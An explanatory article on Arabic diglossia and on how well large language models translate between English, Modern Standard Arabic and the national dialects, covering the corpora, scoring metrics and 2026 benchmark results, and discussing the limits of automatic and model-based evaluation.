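# Why large language models translate Arabic dialects worse than standard Arabic

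## Standard Arabic, the dialects, and how a language model translates

Almost all of Arabic's more than 420 million speakers live with two forms of the language. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the written standard of news, books, schools and official documents, and is much the same from Morocco to Oman. In speech, people use dialects, which differ between countries and cities and have no official spelling. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, translate MSA better than they translate the dialects, and they do worst when a user asks them to write in a dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of models on MSA and fifteen national dialects. Most of the models could translate English into good MSA, and most could translate dialect into good English, but only some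 could translate English into the requested dialect.

### Two forms of one language

Linguists use the word diglossia for a community that uses one variety of a language for formal writing and another for everyday talk. Arab children grow up speaking the dialect of their town and learn MSA at school, much as a second language. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody speaks MSA natively and that many people with little schooling never master it. Even people who read it easily find it awkward to improvise in, and guests on television talk shows, where MSA is expected, keep switching between it and their own dialect. People used to write mostly in MSA, but with text messages, forums and social media they now write in dialect every day, using whatever spelling seems right to them.

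Much of the research on translating the dialects depends on MADAR, a parallel corpus (a set of sentences paired with their translations) described in *The MADAR Arabic Dialect Corpus and Lexicon* (Bouamor, Habash and colleagues, 2018). Its sentences are like those in tourist phrasebooks and average 6.5 words. Native speakers from 25 Arab cities translated 2,000 sentences, and speakers from five of those cities (Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis) translated 10,000 more. They worked from English or French because translators who start from an MSA sentence tend to carry over its words. The project gave them no spelling rules.

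No grouping of the dialects is generally accepted. The table uses MADAR's grouping, except that it separates Iraq from the Gulf. The table's last column gives words for "very" from the lexicon that accompanies the corpus.

| Region | Countries | MADAR cities | "Very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghreb | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya | Rabat, Fes, Algiers, Tunis, Sfax, Tripoli, Benghazi | *bezzaf* (Rabat), *barsha* (Tunis), *halba* (Tripoli) |
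| Nile Valley | Egypt, Sudan | Cairo, Alexandria, Aswan, Khartoum | *awi* (Cairo), *shadid* (Khartoum) |
| Levant | Lebanon, Syria, Jordan, Palestine | Beirut, Damascus, Aleppo, Jerusalem, Amman, Salt | *ktir* |
| Iraq | Iraq | Baghdad, Basra, Mosul | *kullish* (Baghdad) |
| Gulf | Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours | Riyadh, Jeddah, Doha, Muscat | *marra* (Jeddah), *wayid* (Doha) |
| Yemen | Yemen | Sana'a | *gawi* |

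These varieties differ most in vocabulary. In MADAR's travel phrases, two varieties share 25.8% of their vocabulary on average. The dialects of Amman and Jerusalem share 54.4%, the most of any pair, while those of Alexandria and the Tunisian city of Sfax share under 13%. Muscat's dialect shares the most vocabulary with MSA, at 37.5%, and Sfax's shares the least, at about 12%. Inconsistent spelling lowers all these figures, because a word that two translators spell differently counts as two words.

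How close a dialect is to MSA also depends a great deal on what the text is about. For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had translators put some 3,000 exam questions into five dialects. The similarity to MSA was 0.70 for Saudi, 0.61 for Emirati, 0.59 for Egyptian, 0.51 for Syrian and 0.41 for Moroccan. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two vocabularies share by the number of words that occur in either. It would give a lower figure than MADAR's measure on the same text, so the exam questions are indeed much closer to MSA than the travel phrases. A question about macroeconomics takes its terms from MSA, and the translators had instructions to keep MSA words where they sound natural. The ranking of the dialects also varies. *Similarities between Arabic Dialects* (2021) cites an earlier comparison, on corpora without any Gulf text, that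 put Levantine Arabic nearest to MSA. In all three comparisons, a North African variety was farthest from MSA.

The varieties differ less in grammar. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, mapped the grammatical structure of 1,000 MADAR sentences in MSA and five city dialects. The frequencies of different construction types were 93% to 98% similar between any two varieties. But where they could match both a word and the word governing it across varieties, the local structure was identical only about 74% of the time. For instance, MSA tends to put the verb before the subject, while all five dialects tend to put the subject first. Prefixes can also be very misleading, since the written form *nktb* means "we write" in MSA, Cairo, Beirut and Doha but "I write" in Tunis and Rabat.

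It is less clear how well speakers of distant dialects understand each other, because linguists have done little research on it (Shiri, *The Mutual Intelligibility of Arabic Dialects*). Robinson and colleagues repeat an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as close as Spanish and Romanian. But many individual sentences could come from more than one region. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) asked speakers from eleven countries whether someone from their country could have written each of 978 dialect tweets. The answer was yes in at least two regions for 56% of the tweets, and in all five of the study's regions for 12%.

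At the other extreme are sentences for which the varieties have no written word in common. Robinson and colleagues give this one, which means "I want to tell you something very good":

| Variety | Sentence | Pronunciation (approximate) | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | *urid an ukhbirak bi-shay' jayyid jiddan* | I-want that I-inform-you of-thing good very |
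| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | *ayiz a'ullak haga kwayyisa awi* | wanting I-say-to-you thing good very |
| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | *biddi 'ullak ishi ktir mnih* | I-want I-say-to-you thing very good |

An Arabic speaker would notice similarities here that the zero doesn't reflect. Egyptian and Jordanian use the same verb for "say" but spell it differently, and Jordanian *ishi* is a shortened form of MSA *shay'*. A program that only checks whether written words are identical misses both similarities.

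### How a model comes to translate

A dedicated translation system learns to translate from millions of sentences paired with their translations. The best-known recent example is NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), which Meta released in 2022 for some 200 languages. Such a system has little to learn from where pairs are scarce. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *Lost in Machine Translation* (2018), the computational linguist Nizar Habash explained that developers had large collections of English paired with MSA and plenty of dialect from social media, but hardly anyone had translated the dialect.

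A general-purpose model, built for many languages and tasks, learns to translate differently, starting with pretraining. Developers assemble a very large body of text and split it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. The model can learn to translate this way without being given translation as a task, because some web pages show a sentence followed by its translation in another language, and the best way to predict the second sentence is to translate the first.

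Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much of this accidental translation material was used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only 0.34% of the documents and document fragments in its 780 billion tokens of training text contained a sentence together with its translation, but these included more than 30 million pairs across the 44 languages studied. The researchers then trained smaller models without the pairs. At one billion parameters, translation from widely used languages into English lost 7.4 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score explained below. At eight billion, the loss was only two or three points, so larger models seem to rely less on such pairs. The number of pairs in a language was also closely correlated (0.94) with the amount of ordinary text in that language. The study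 counted Arabic as one language, so its figures don't separate dialect from MSA.

Developers can also add parallel text on purpose. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained a series of 1.1-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in how they were trained on English–Indonesian and English–Chinese sentence pairs. Two of the models were trained on the same sentences, but one had each Indonesian or Chinese sentence next to its translation, while the other had it next to an unrelated English sentence. From English into Indonesian, the first scored 21.95 BLEU and the second 1.98. Moving the translation pairs to the end of training raised the score to 35.91. A model given only English-to-Indonesian pairs at the end reached 44.19, close to NLLB's 44.64, but models trained in one direction could not translate in the other. The models were very small by current standards and the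 researchers ran each experiment once, but chance is unlikely to explain a twenty-point gap between two arrangements of the same text.

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on human judgements of which of two answers is better, until it responds to requests. Robinson and colleagues observe that the Arabic in this training data is typically MSA, or at least official in tone.

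The last step is to give the model a prompt, or request. Jon and colleagues asked either for a translation into Arabic, without naming a variety, or for one into a specific variety, as in "Translate into Egyptian Arabic". A user can also include a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The model then writes its translation one token at a time.

This route may give a general-purpose model an advantage over a dedicated translation system, because the model can learn a dialect from untranslated posts and songs, learn translation from English–MSA pairs, and combine the two. Whether it does so depends on how much dialect its training text contains and how readily it uses what it has learned.

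### Directions of translation

Translation from dialect into English tests whether a model understands the dialect, since it has seen more than enough English to phrase the answer. Translation from English into dialect tests whether it can write the dialect, and a model can fail by answering in the wrong language. When Briakou and colleagues gave PaLM a plain prompt with the language names in English, it answered in the right language 99% of the time when translating into English and 69% of the time when translating out of it. Writing each language's name in that language raised the 69% to 97%. Getting a model to answer in dialect is harder still, because an answer in MSA is also in Arabic.

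Robinson and colleagues add translation between MSA and a dialect, in both directions, to test whether a model can distinguish the two. Because the varieties share words, copying the input unchanged already gets some credit, so a model's score is meaningful only if it beats that baseline.

### How researchers score a translation

The usual method compares the machine's output with a reference translation, one that a human made from the same source. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the most widely used version in 2002 as a cheap stand-in for human judges. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length it takes the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and it gives no extra credit for repeating a run more often than the reference does. Calling these shares p1 to p4, the score is

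BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

multiplied by 100. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it falls below 1. Without it a model could score well by writing only the words it was sure of.

chrF does the same kind of comparison with letters. It takes runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and computes two averages over the six lengths: P, the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and R, the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output. It combines them as

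chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

again multiplied by 100. The standard setting, which Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* documents, is β = 2. It gives R more weight than P, so leaving something out costs more than adding something.

A sentence from MADAR, "This room is too small" in English, illustrates both. Suppose the Cairo translation is the reference and a model has produced either the Alexandria version or the MSA one. The spelling follows Jon and colleagues, who merge variant forms of the same letter before scoring.

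| Version | Sentence | Words that match | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo (reference) | الاوضه دي صغيره اوي | | |
| Alexandria | الاوضه دي صغيره جدا | 3 of 4 | 78.5 |
| MSA | هذه الغرفه صغيره جدا | 1 of 4 | 24.3 |

The Alexandria sentence differs only in its last word, *giddan* for *awi*, both meaning "very". Three of its four single words match, as do two of three word pairs and one of two triples. The only run of four words does not match, so p4 is zero, which makes the whole product zero. To avoid this, testers add up the matches over an entire test set before they calculate BLEU. The score falls less when letters are counted, since 14 of 16 single letters match, then 12 of 15 pairs, 11 of 14 triples, and so on down to 8 of 11 runs of six. The average is 0.785. Both sentences have sixteen letters, so P and R are equal and the formula gives the same number. For the MSA sentence, P is 0.23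 and R is 0.25, and most of both values comes from the shared word for "small".

The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The Alexandria sentence loses more than twenty points for using *giddan*, a word that a Cairene might well have used, since MADAR's own lexicon lists it as a Cairo word.

Two newer kinds of score are designed to measure more than surface matching. A learned metric such as COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings to predict the rating a translation would get. A model used as a judge is a language model instructed to grade translations. Jon and colleagues told theirs to deduct up to 50 points out of 100 for the wrong dialect.

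Researchers use a dialectness score, ALDi, to measure whether the output is dialect, which the overlap scores don't measure directly. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) defines the score as the extent to which a sentence diverges from the standard language, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal. Its Egyptian example starts with the MSA sentence *as'adana r-rajul*, "the man cheered us", and makes it more dialectal in steps. *Ir-ragil as'adna* puts the subject first and changes one letter in "man". *Ir-ragil basatna* replaces the verb with an everyday one that has a related word in MSA, and *ir-ragil shahyasna* uses a verb that has none.

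The scale is based on 127,835 sentences, mostly reader comments, from the websites of three newspapers. At least three people had labelled each sentence as MSA, a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. Keleg and colleagues converted the labels to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and averaged them, so a comment with two votes for "a little" and one for "mostly" scores 0.56. They then trained a small Arabic language model to predict the average for new sentences. The newspapers were Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi, and few of the comments were Maghrebi, but the model also worked reasonably well on other dialects.

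ALDi doesn't identify which dialect a sentence is in, so Robinson and colleagues multiply it by a second program's estimate of the probability that the sentence comes from the requested country. A reply in MSA gets close to zero on the combined score, ADI2, and so does a reply in fluent Syrian to someone who asked for Moroccan.

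## How large the translation gap is, and how far the scores can be trusted

Two research teams measured the gap in 2026. Jon and colleagues tested translation between English and sixteen varieties of Arabic, and a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi tested translation between MSA and the dialects of thirteen countries. Both found that most models translate into dialect less well than out of it. The size of the difference is less certain, because most of the scores come from comparing an output with a single human translation, and such scores depend on much besides the output's quality.

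### From English into sixteen varieties, and back

In a study presented at a workshop in March 2026, Jon and colleagues tested 17 models, although the number given in the paper's text is 16. They used 32 test sets from MADAR that cover MSA and 15 national dialects. Two of the models were commercial, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, which are small versions of a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The other 15 have downloadable weights. Most of these are general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and four specialize in Arabic, including two sizes of Jais 2.

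The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's scores for translation from English when the prompt named the variety. When the prompt asked only for "Arabic", most of the dialect scores were far lower.

| Variety requested | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52.2 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 51.1 | 20.8 |
| Palestinian | 50.5 | 20.9 |
| Jordanian | 50.0 | 20.7 |
| Sudanese | 48.9 | 19.3 |
| MSA | 48.2 | 16.4 |
| Saudi | 47.3 | 16.1 |
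| Omani | 46.9 | 18.6 |
| Yemeni | 46.3 | 15.6 |
| Iraqi | 44.8 | 14.6 |
| Lebanese | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| Qatari | 43.9 | 14.0 |
| Libyan | 43.1 | 13.4 |
| Moroccan | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| Algerian | 40.1 | 11.6 |
| Tunisian | 36.1 | 7.6 |

The Egyptian and Tunisian scores differ by 16 chrF points, and the four lowest scores are all for Maghrebi dialects. Five dialects score higher than MSA, which is unexpected because the model is supposed to write MSA best.

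Jon and colleagues ranked the models in two ways and got a different winner each time. When they ranked the models by chrF on each test set and averaged the ranks, GPT-4.1-mini came first, with the best score on 16 of the 32 sets against 14 for Jais-2-70B. When they pooled all the sentences, Jais-2-70B led by seven points, so its wins must have come by wide margins or on the larger sets.

| Model | Average rank | chrF, all sets pooled | BLEU, all sets pooled |
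|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 2.9 | 51.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1 | 44.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 |
| Jais-2-8B | 7.8 | 41.6 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.3 | 39.2 | 10.5 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 6.0 | 39.1 | 11.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 6.7 | 38.0 | 9.9 |
| Command A Translate | 7.1 | 37.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.6 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 11.1 | 33.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 27.8 | 4.6 |

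Eleven of the 17 models have a pooled BLEU below 10, which Jon and colleagues say usually means a translation is unusable. Most of the same models score well on the MSA test set.

Scores are higher for translation from Arabic into English, and the models are much closer together, although Jais-2-70B did best on every test set. Some of the increase may be because English words have fewer forms than Arabic ones, so a correct translation is more likely to match the reference word for word.

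### Between MSA and thirteen dialects

The MBZUAI test covers translation between MSA and Arabic dialects, without English. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. An OpenAI model drafted conversations in MSA about everyday matters such as food, weddings and holidays. Two native speakers from each of the thirteen countries corrected the drafts and then put them into their own dialect, with instructions not to translate literally. The resulting dataset, ArabCulture-Dialogue, has 3,471 conversations of about six turns and fifty words, each in MSA and in one dialect, so it can test translation in both directions.

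The team tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt named the country and region and contained no worked examples. The paper reports BLEU from 0 to 1, and the table multiplies it by 100. The table also gives two measures of the dialect output, its dialectness score (ALDi) and an overall rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-5.

| Model | BLEU, MSA to dialect | BLEU, dialect to MSA | ALDi of dialect output | Judge's rating of dialect output |
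|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 0.61 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 43.0 | 0.67 | 4.19 |
| ALLaM-7B | 19.6 | 40.5 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 15.6 | 36.7 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Command R7B Arabic | 15.2 | 31.0 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| Jais-7B | 12.9 | 17.8 | 0.11 | 2.44 |
| Hala-9B | 12.2 | 31.5 | 0.06 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.5 | 26.5 | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | 31.9 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
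| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 24.2 | 0.51 | 1.34 |
| SILMA-9B | 3.5 | 21.8 | 0.39 | 1.30 |
| Human reference | | | 0.61 | 3.86 |

All eleven models score lower when translating into dialect. The prompt asked for dialect, but Hala-9B and Qwen3-8B produced something very close to MSA. They still scored about 12 BLEU, which roughly shows how many points shared vocabulary alone can earn in this test. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B produced output nearly as dialectal as the human translations, yet they scored lower than the models that stayed in MSA, and the judge gave them less than 2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A few outputs also contained text besides the translation, which lowers BLEU.

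In a separate task, the team asked models to continue a conversation in a named dialect, then ran the replies through GlotLID, a language-identification program. GlotLID classified 50.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 45.4% of GPT-5's as the requested dialect. The figure was 36.3% for ALLaM-7B and at most 21% for every other small model.

### Scores against different references

The 16-point gap between GPT-5's scores for MSA (43.4) and dialect (27.6) does not reliably measure how much worse it is at dialect. The same subtraction on the MADAR scores would make GPT-4.1-mini four points better at Egyptian than at MSA. On ArabCulture-Dialogue, GPT-5 scored 36.6 from MSA into Egyptian and 34.7 from Egyptian into MSA, but 23.3 from MSA into Jordanian and 54.5 from Jordanian into MSA. If these differences measured skill, GPT-5 would write Egyptian better than MSA, and Jordanian less than half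 as well as MSA. But the judge rated its Jordanian translations almost as highly as its Egyptian ones, at 4.67 and 4.74.

Each variety has its own reference translations, so translations of equal quality can score differently from one variety to another. *AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which one task was to translate customers' banking questions between six dialects. A baseline system that returned the source sentence unchanged scored 17.3 against Lebanese references and 5.1 against Tunisian ones. The measure was spBLEU, which is BLEU counted over word pieces instead of whole words, so these scores are not comparable with those above.

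MADAR has the same problem. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1-mini only for Arabic, its answers, presumably mostly in MSA, scored a chrF of 48.5 against the MSA references and 50.7 against the Omani ones.

ArabCulture-Dialogue also has a bias of its own. Its MSA side began as an OpenAI model's draft, so translations into MSA are scored against wording that came partly from a similar model. That could raise every dialect-to-MSA score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores within half a point of GPT-5 in that direction, so coming from the same company as the drafting model seems to matter little, but models from different companies may still phrase things more like one another than like a person. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics could exaggerate the gap.

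Comparing models against the same references is safer. ALLaM-7B reaches 93% of GPT-5's score when translating into MSA but 71% when translating into dialect. The shares are 85% and 57% for Fanar-1-9B, and 74% and 26% for Gemma-2-9B. Of the nine small models, only Jais-7B does relatively better in dialect, and it seems to have copied much of its input, because its "MSA" had a dialectness score (ALDi) of 0.51 and its "dialect" had 0.11. The gap is therefore larger for nearly all the small models than for GPT-5, whatever its exact size for GPT-5.

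### One reference among many right answers

BLEU and chrF score an output by how closely it resembles one translator's version. A translator writing in a dialect has more choices than usual about which everyday word to use, how to spell it, and whether to borrow a French or English term. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against the references in their own competition penalises acceptable variants of all these kinds, and they recommend several references per sentence or human judges who know the dialect.

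English also doesn't mark the gender of "you", but Arabic needs a masculine or a feminine form. Either can be right, but the reference contains only one, so a correct translation may not match it. Jon and colleagues noticed that Command R often chose the feminine where other models defaulted to the masculine.

Inconsistent spelling may matter less within a single test set than one might expect. The dialect half of ArabCulture-Dialogue contains 30,894 distinct words and the MSA half 22,116, although the MSA half is longer overall. Most of the extra vocabulary comes from pooling thirteen dialects, because the counts are similar within each country. The Algerian conversations have 4,259 distinct words in dialect and 4,309 in MSA, the Saudi ones have 4,111 and 4,112, and the Palestinian ones, which differ most, have 4,674 and 4,259. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest instead that the lack of a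 standard spelling explains the larger dialect vocabulary. The two translators in each country may have spelled fairly consistently, though simpler word endings in the dialects could hide some variation. If so, spelling lowers scores mainly when a model spells words differently from the translators.

Results from the banking task fit this. The winning system used Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters, and showed it examples of the target dialect. The runner-up used a version of NLLB with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it further on sentences from the collection the test was drawn from. They matched questions by topic for some dialects but had to use machine-generated text for Egyptian and Lebanese.

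| Target dialect | Gemma-based winner, spBLEU | NLLB-based runner-up, spBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 36.5 | 13.5 |
| Lebanese | 35.0 | 14.7 |
| Saudi | 26.6 | 37.6 |
| Moroccan | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| Palestinian | 20.5 | 29.4 |
| Tunisian | 16.4 | 27.2 |

The tiny model had probably learned how these particular translators write, where it had their sentences to train on, and is unlikely to be truly better at Tunisian and so much worse at Egyptian. If so, a ten-point gap between two systems can reflect familiarity with a dataset's conventions, which a general-purpose model has no way to infer.

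References can also be poor examples of the dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dialect conversations, which translators wrote from MSA, still read like translations. Larger collections have this problem too. For *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), 55 contributors from thirteen countries translated English conversations, and a second speaker from the same country revised each one. Of the 28 contributors who answered a survey, 24 had used an AI system or a translation program at some stage, mostly to look up technical terms. Some had a program produce an MSA version, then adapted it by hand. Contributors also complained that staying faithful to the English made their sentences sound unnatural. *Alexandria* also cites a finding that the Moroccan sentences in FLORES+, a widely used multilingual test, were essentially MSA.

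A model that leans towards MSA scores higher when the reference translation leans the same way. This makes the gap look smaller, whereas using a single reference makes it look larger because one reference covers few of the valid translations. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Which dialect is it?

GPT-5's replies were scored as matching the requested dialect 45% of the time, but much of the shortfall comes from the labels.

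GlotLID scored every model at zero for Emirati, Libyan, Sudanese and Yemeni. MBZUAI's own summary of the research, *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), presents these zeros as a result about the models, but the paper's appendix attributes them in part to a mismatch between GlotLID's labels and the countries. For instance, GlotLID labelled a GPT-5 reply in plainly Gulf Arabic as the dialect of central Saudi Arabia. Leaving out the four countries raises GPT-5's share to about 66%.

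If any dialect from the right region counts as correct, GPT-5 scores 93% for North Africa, 73% for the Nile Valley, 65% for the Levant and 61% for the Gulf including Yemen, or about 73% over all conversations. By the strict count it scores only 4.5% for Algerian, so the program must have assigned most of its Algerian replies to a neighbouring country. When the prompt asked for MSA, the program labelled only 72% of GPT-5's replies as MSA. GPT-5's translations into MSA have an ALDi of 0.03, so it is unlikely that the other 28% were really in dialect.

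Even a better program would face this difficulty, because many sentences, including more than half of the tweets that Keleg and colleagues studied, have no single right label. Length was a weak guide to which tweets were ambiguous, although other researchers have often assumed that only short sentences are. Many tweets of 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries, and the correlation between length and the number of valid countries was only -0.28. The correlation with the dialectness score was stronger, at -0.52, so a sentence with strongly dialectal features is more likely to belong to one place. Only 11 tweets were valid in Yemen and in no other region.

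Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling...*, trained a program to decide whether a tweet could be Egyptian, using tweets from other countries as examples of text that could not be. An Egyptian then read 50 of the foreign tweets that were hardest for the program to reject, and judged that 47 of them could be Egyptian. The team then trained a dialect identifier that can give a sentence several labels. It reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a program gives wrong labels and when it misses right ones.

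Using a large language model to identify the dialect introduces its own distortions. Jon and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B labelled far more of the human translations in MADAR as Lebanese than Jais-2-70B did.

A dialect identifier's label is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote in the wrong dialect. The label is stronger evidence when it is "MSA", because MSA differs more from the dialects than they differ from each other, and ALDi scores can confirm it.

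### Scores produced by other models

COMET, the learned metric, predicts a human rating instead of counting shared words. But it has no setting for the target language or dialect, so it does not detect when a translation is in the wrong variety. Jon and colleagues found that it scored MSA output above correct dialect, which means a model that ignores a request for dialect can score higher than one that follows it. Giving COMET the dialect reference helped only a little.

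This may have affected the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers an annual translation competition that included English to Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. Among the top nine systems, it had the lowest score on both COMET-type metrics but the highest from GPT-4.1 as a judge, at 84.5 against 75.4 for the next system. We would expect these scores if Gemini wrote more authentic Egyptian Arabic than its rivals, but also if the rivals' developers had tuned their systems towards COMET.

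A judge model can take instructions about dialect, but its scores may still be unreliable. When GPT-5 judged translations in ArabCulture-Dialogue, it rated its own dialect translations at 4.53 and the native speakers' at 3.86. In MSA, it gave itself 4.77 and the human references 4.18. GPT-5 may favour its own style, but that can't be the only reason, because it also rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's dialect translations above the human ones, at 4.19. The translators had instructions to write natural speech and avoid literal renderings, and a strict judge comparing line by line could mark the resulting differences as inaccuracies. GPT-5 gave the human translations 4.13 for preserving the meaning and its own 4.92.

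Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's on small samples in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati. On meaning, the ratings differed by less than half a point for GPT-5's translations into dialect and by 0.9 to 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B's. On the fluency of Qwen3-8B's Emirati, they differed by 3.4 points on a scale with a maximum of 4. The comparison covered meaning and fluency but not the dialect rating, which matters most here.

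Newer models also still have difficulty finding errors automatically. Another task in El Mekki and colleagues' competition was to mark the faulty stretches in translations into five dialects. The winning system used GPT-5.5 to propose errors and a smaller Arabic model to adjust their boundaries. Measured against the experts' markings, it reached an F1 of 54 out of 100 when any overlap counted and 23 when the stretches had to match exactly.

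### Test sentences in the training data

MADAR has been public since 2018, and most developers don't publish their training data. Jon and colleagues warn that some of the models may have been trained on the sentences used to test them. The concern is greatest for Jais-2-70B, whose lead comes from large wins on part of the data. *Jais 2* (2026) lists several parallel dialect corpora in the model's instruction-training data. One is a set of 2,000 sentences from 2014 that native speakers translated into Egyptian, Tunisian, Jordanian, Palestinian and Syrian, much as MADAR's translators did later. Training on such a corpus is legitimate and would improve the model's dialect in general, but it might also teach the model a style that scores well on MADAR. Its use doesn't show whether the model was also trained on MADAR's own sentences.

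Leaked references can only raise scores, however, so they cast doubt on the top of the ranking. Models with a BLEU of 6 or 7 are poor at dialect whether or not they had seen the answers. The two newer tests are also less exposed to leaks. The conversations in ArabCulture-Dialogue probably came too late for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to have trained on them. For the main task of the AlexandriaX competition, translation from English into thirteen dialects, the organisers released only the English side of the test.

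### What native speakers heard

Human evaluators can tell a faulty translation from a correct but unexpected one, and they can judge meaning and dialect separately. Jon and colleagues manually evaluated four of their models' translations of the first 100 sentences of one Egyptian test set. They scored accuracy and dialectness from 0 to 100 and counted errors by type.

| Model | Accuracy | Dialectness | All errors | Errors of dialect |
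|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 28 | 7 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 | 69 | 37 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 94 | 69 |

The four models convey the meaning about equally well but differ greatly in whether they produce Egyptian Arabic. Most of EuroLLM-9B's errors were sentences entirely or largely in the wrong variety, usually MSA. GPT-4.1-mini's most common fault was translating too literally. One mistranslation in the sample used the Arabic word for "approximately" to translate "around" in "around here".

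GPT-4.1-mini's scores in this check are close to perfect, but its BLEU over all the Egyptian test sets is 23.6, so low overlap with the reference evidently did not mean bad Egyptian. BLEU and chrF ranked the four systems in roughly the same order as the human raters did, which Jon and colleagues take as mild support for using these metrics. However, four systems are very few for a correlation, and these differed so much in quality that even a crude measure could rank them.

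The sample is also very easy because it consists of short tourist phrases in the dialect with the highest score. The Alexandria project offers a harder test, with 107,000 conversational turns on subjects such as farming, health care and law. El Mekki and colleagues evaluated 24 models on part of it, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All the models did better from dialect into English than the other way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were strongest in both directions. The paper avoids COMET as unreliable for dialect. It also compares three general-purpose models with NLLB on nine dialects, and all three outperformed it on every one. Into Moroccan, NLLB scored 9.8 spBLEU and Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 18.6.

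Native speakers then rated translations into dialect by six of the models, with one to three raters per country and about 500 translations each. On a five-point scale for meaning, the averages were above 3 in every dialect. A second scale measured dialect and fluency together: 5 meant fully authentic, 3 a mixture of dialect and MSA, and 2 correct Arabic that is formal instead of dialectal. Some models scored only about 2 on this scale in some countries. Mauritanian was the worst case, with translations that kept the meaning reasonably well but were often effectively MSA. Saudi and Sudanese translations scored higher on both scales. Gemini 3 Flash and Command A best combined meaning and dialect, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was comparatively weak on dialect in every country. The raters agreed only moderately (0.45 for meaning and 0.56 for dialect, where 1 is perfect agreement), so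 small differences between models should carry little weight.

Expert error counts support the same conclusion. For *LQM* (2026), experts marked 6,113 faulty stretches of text in the output of six models. AlexandriaX reused part of these annotations as training data for its error-finding task. About 58% of the errors in that part were sociolinguistic, the category closest to using the wrong variety or register. The rest fell into five other categories, including meaning and grammar.

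The Alexandria material remains hard to translate, even for systems adapted to it. In the competition's main results, the best entry averaged 33.5 spBLEU over the thirteen dialects, ranging from 42.9 for Syrian to 20.2 for Mauritanian. Alexandria has no MSA translations, so neither it nor the competition can be used to measure how much worse systems translate the dialects than MSA.

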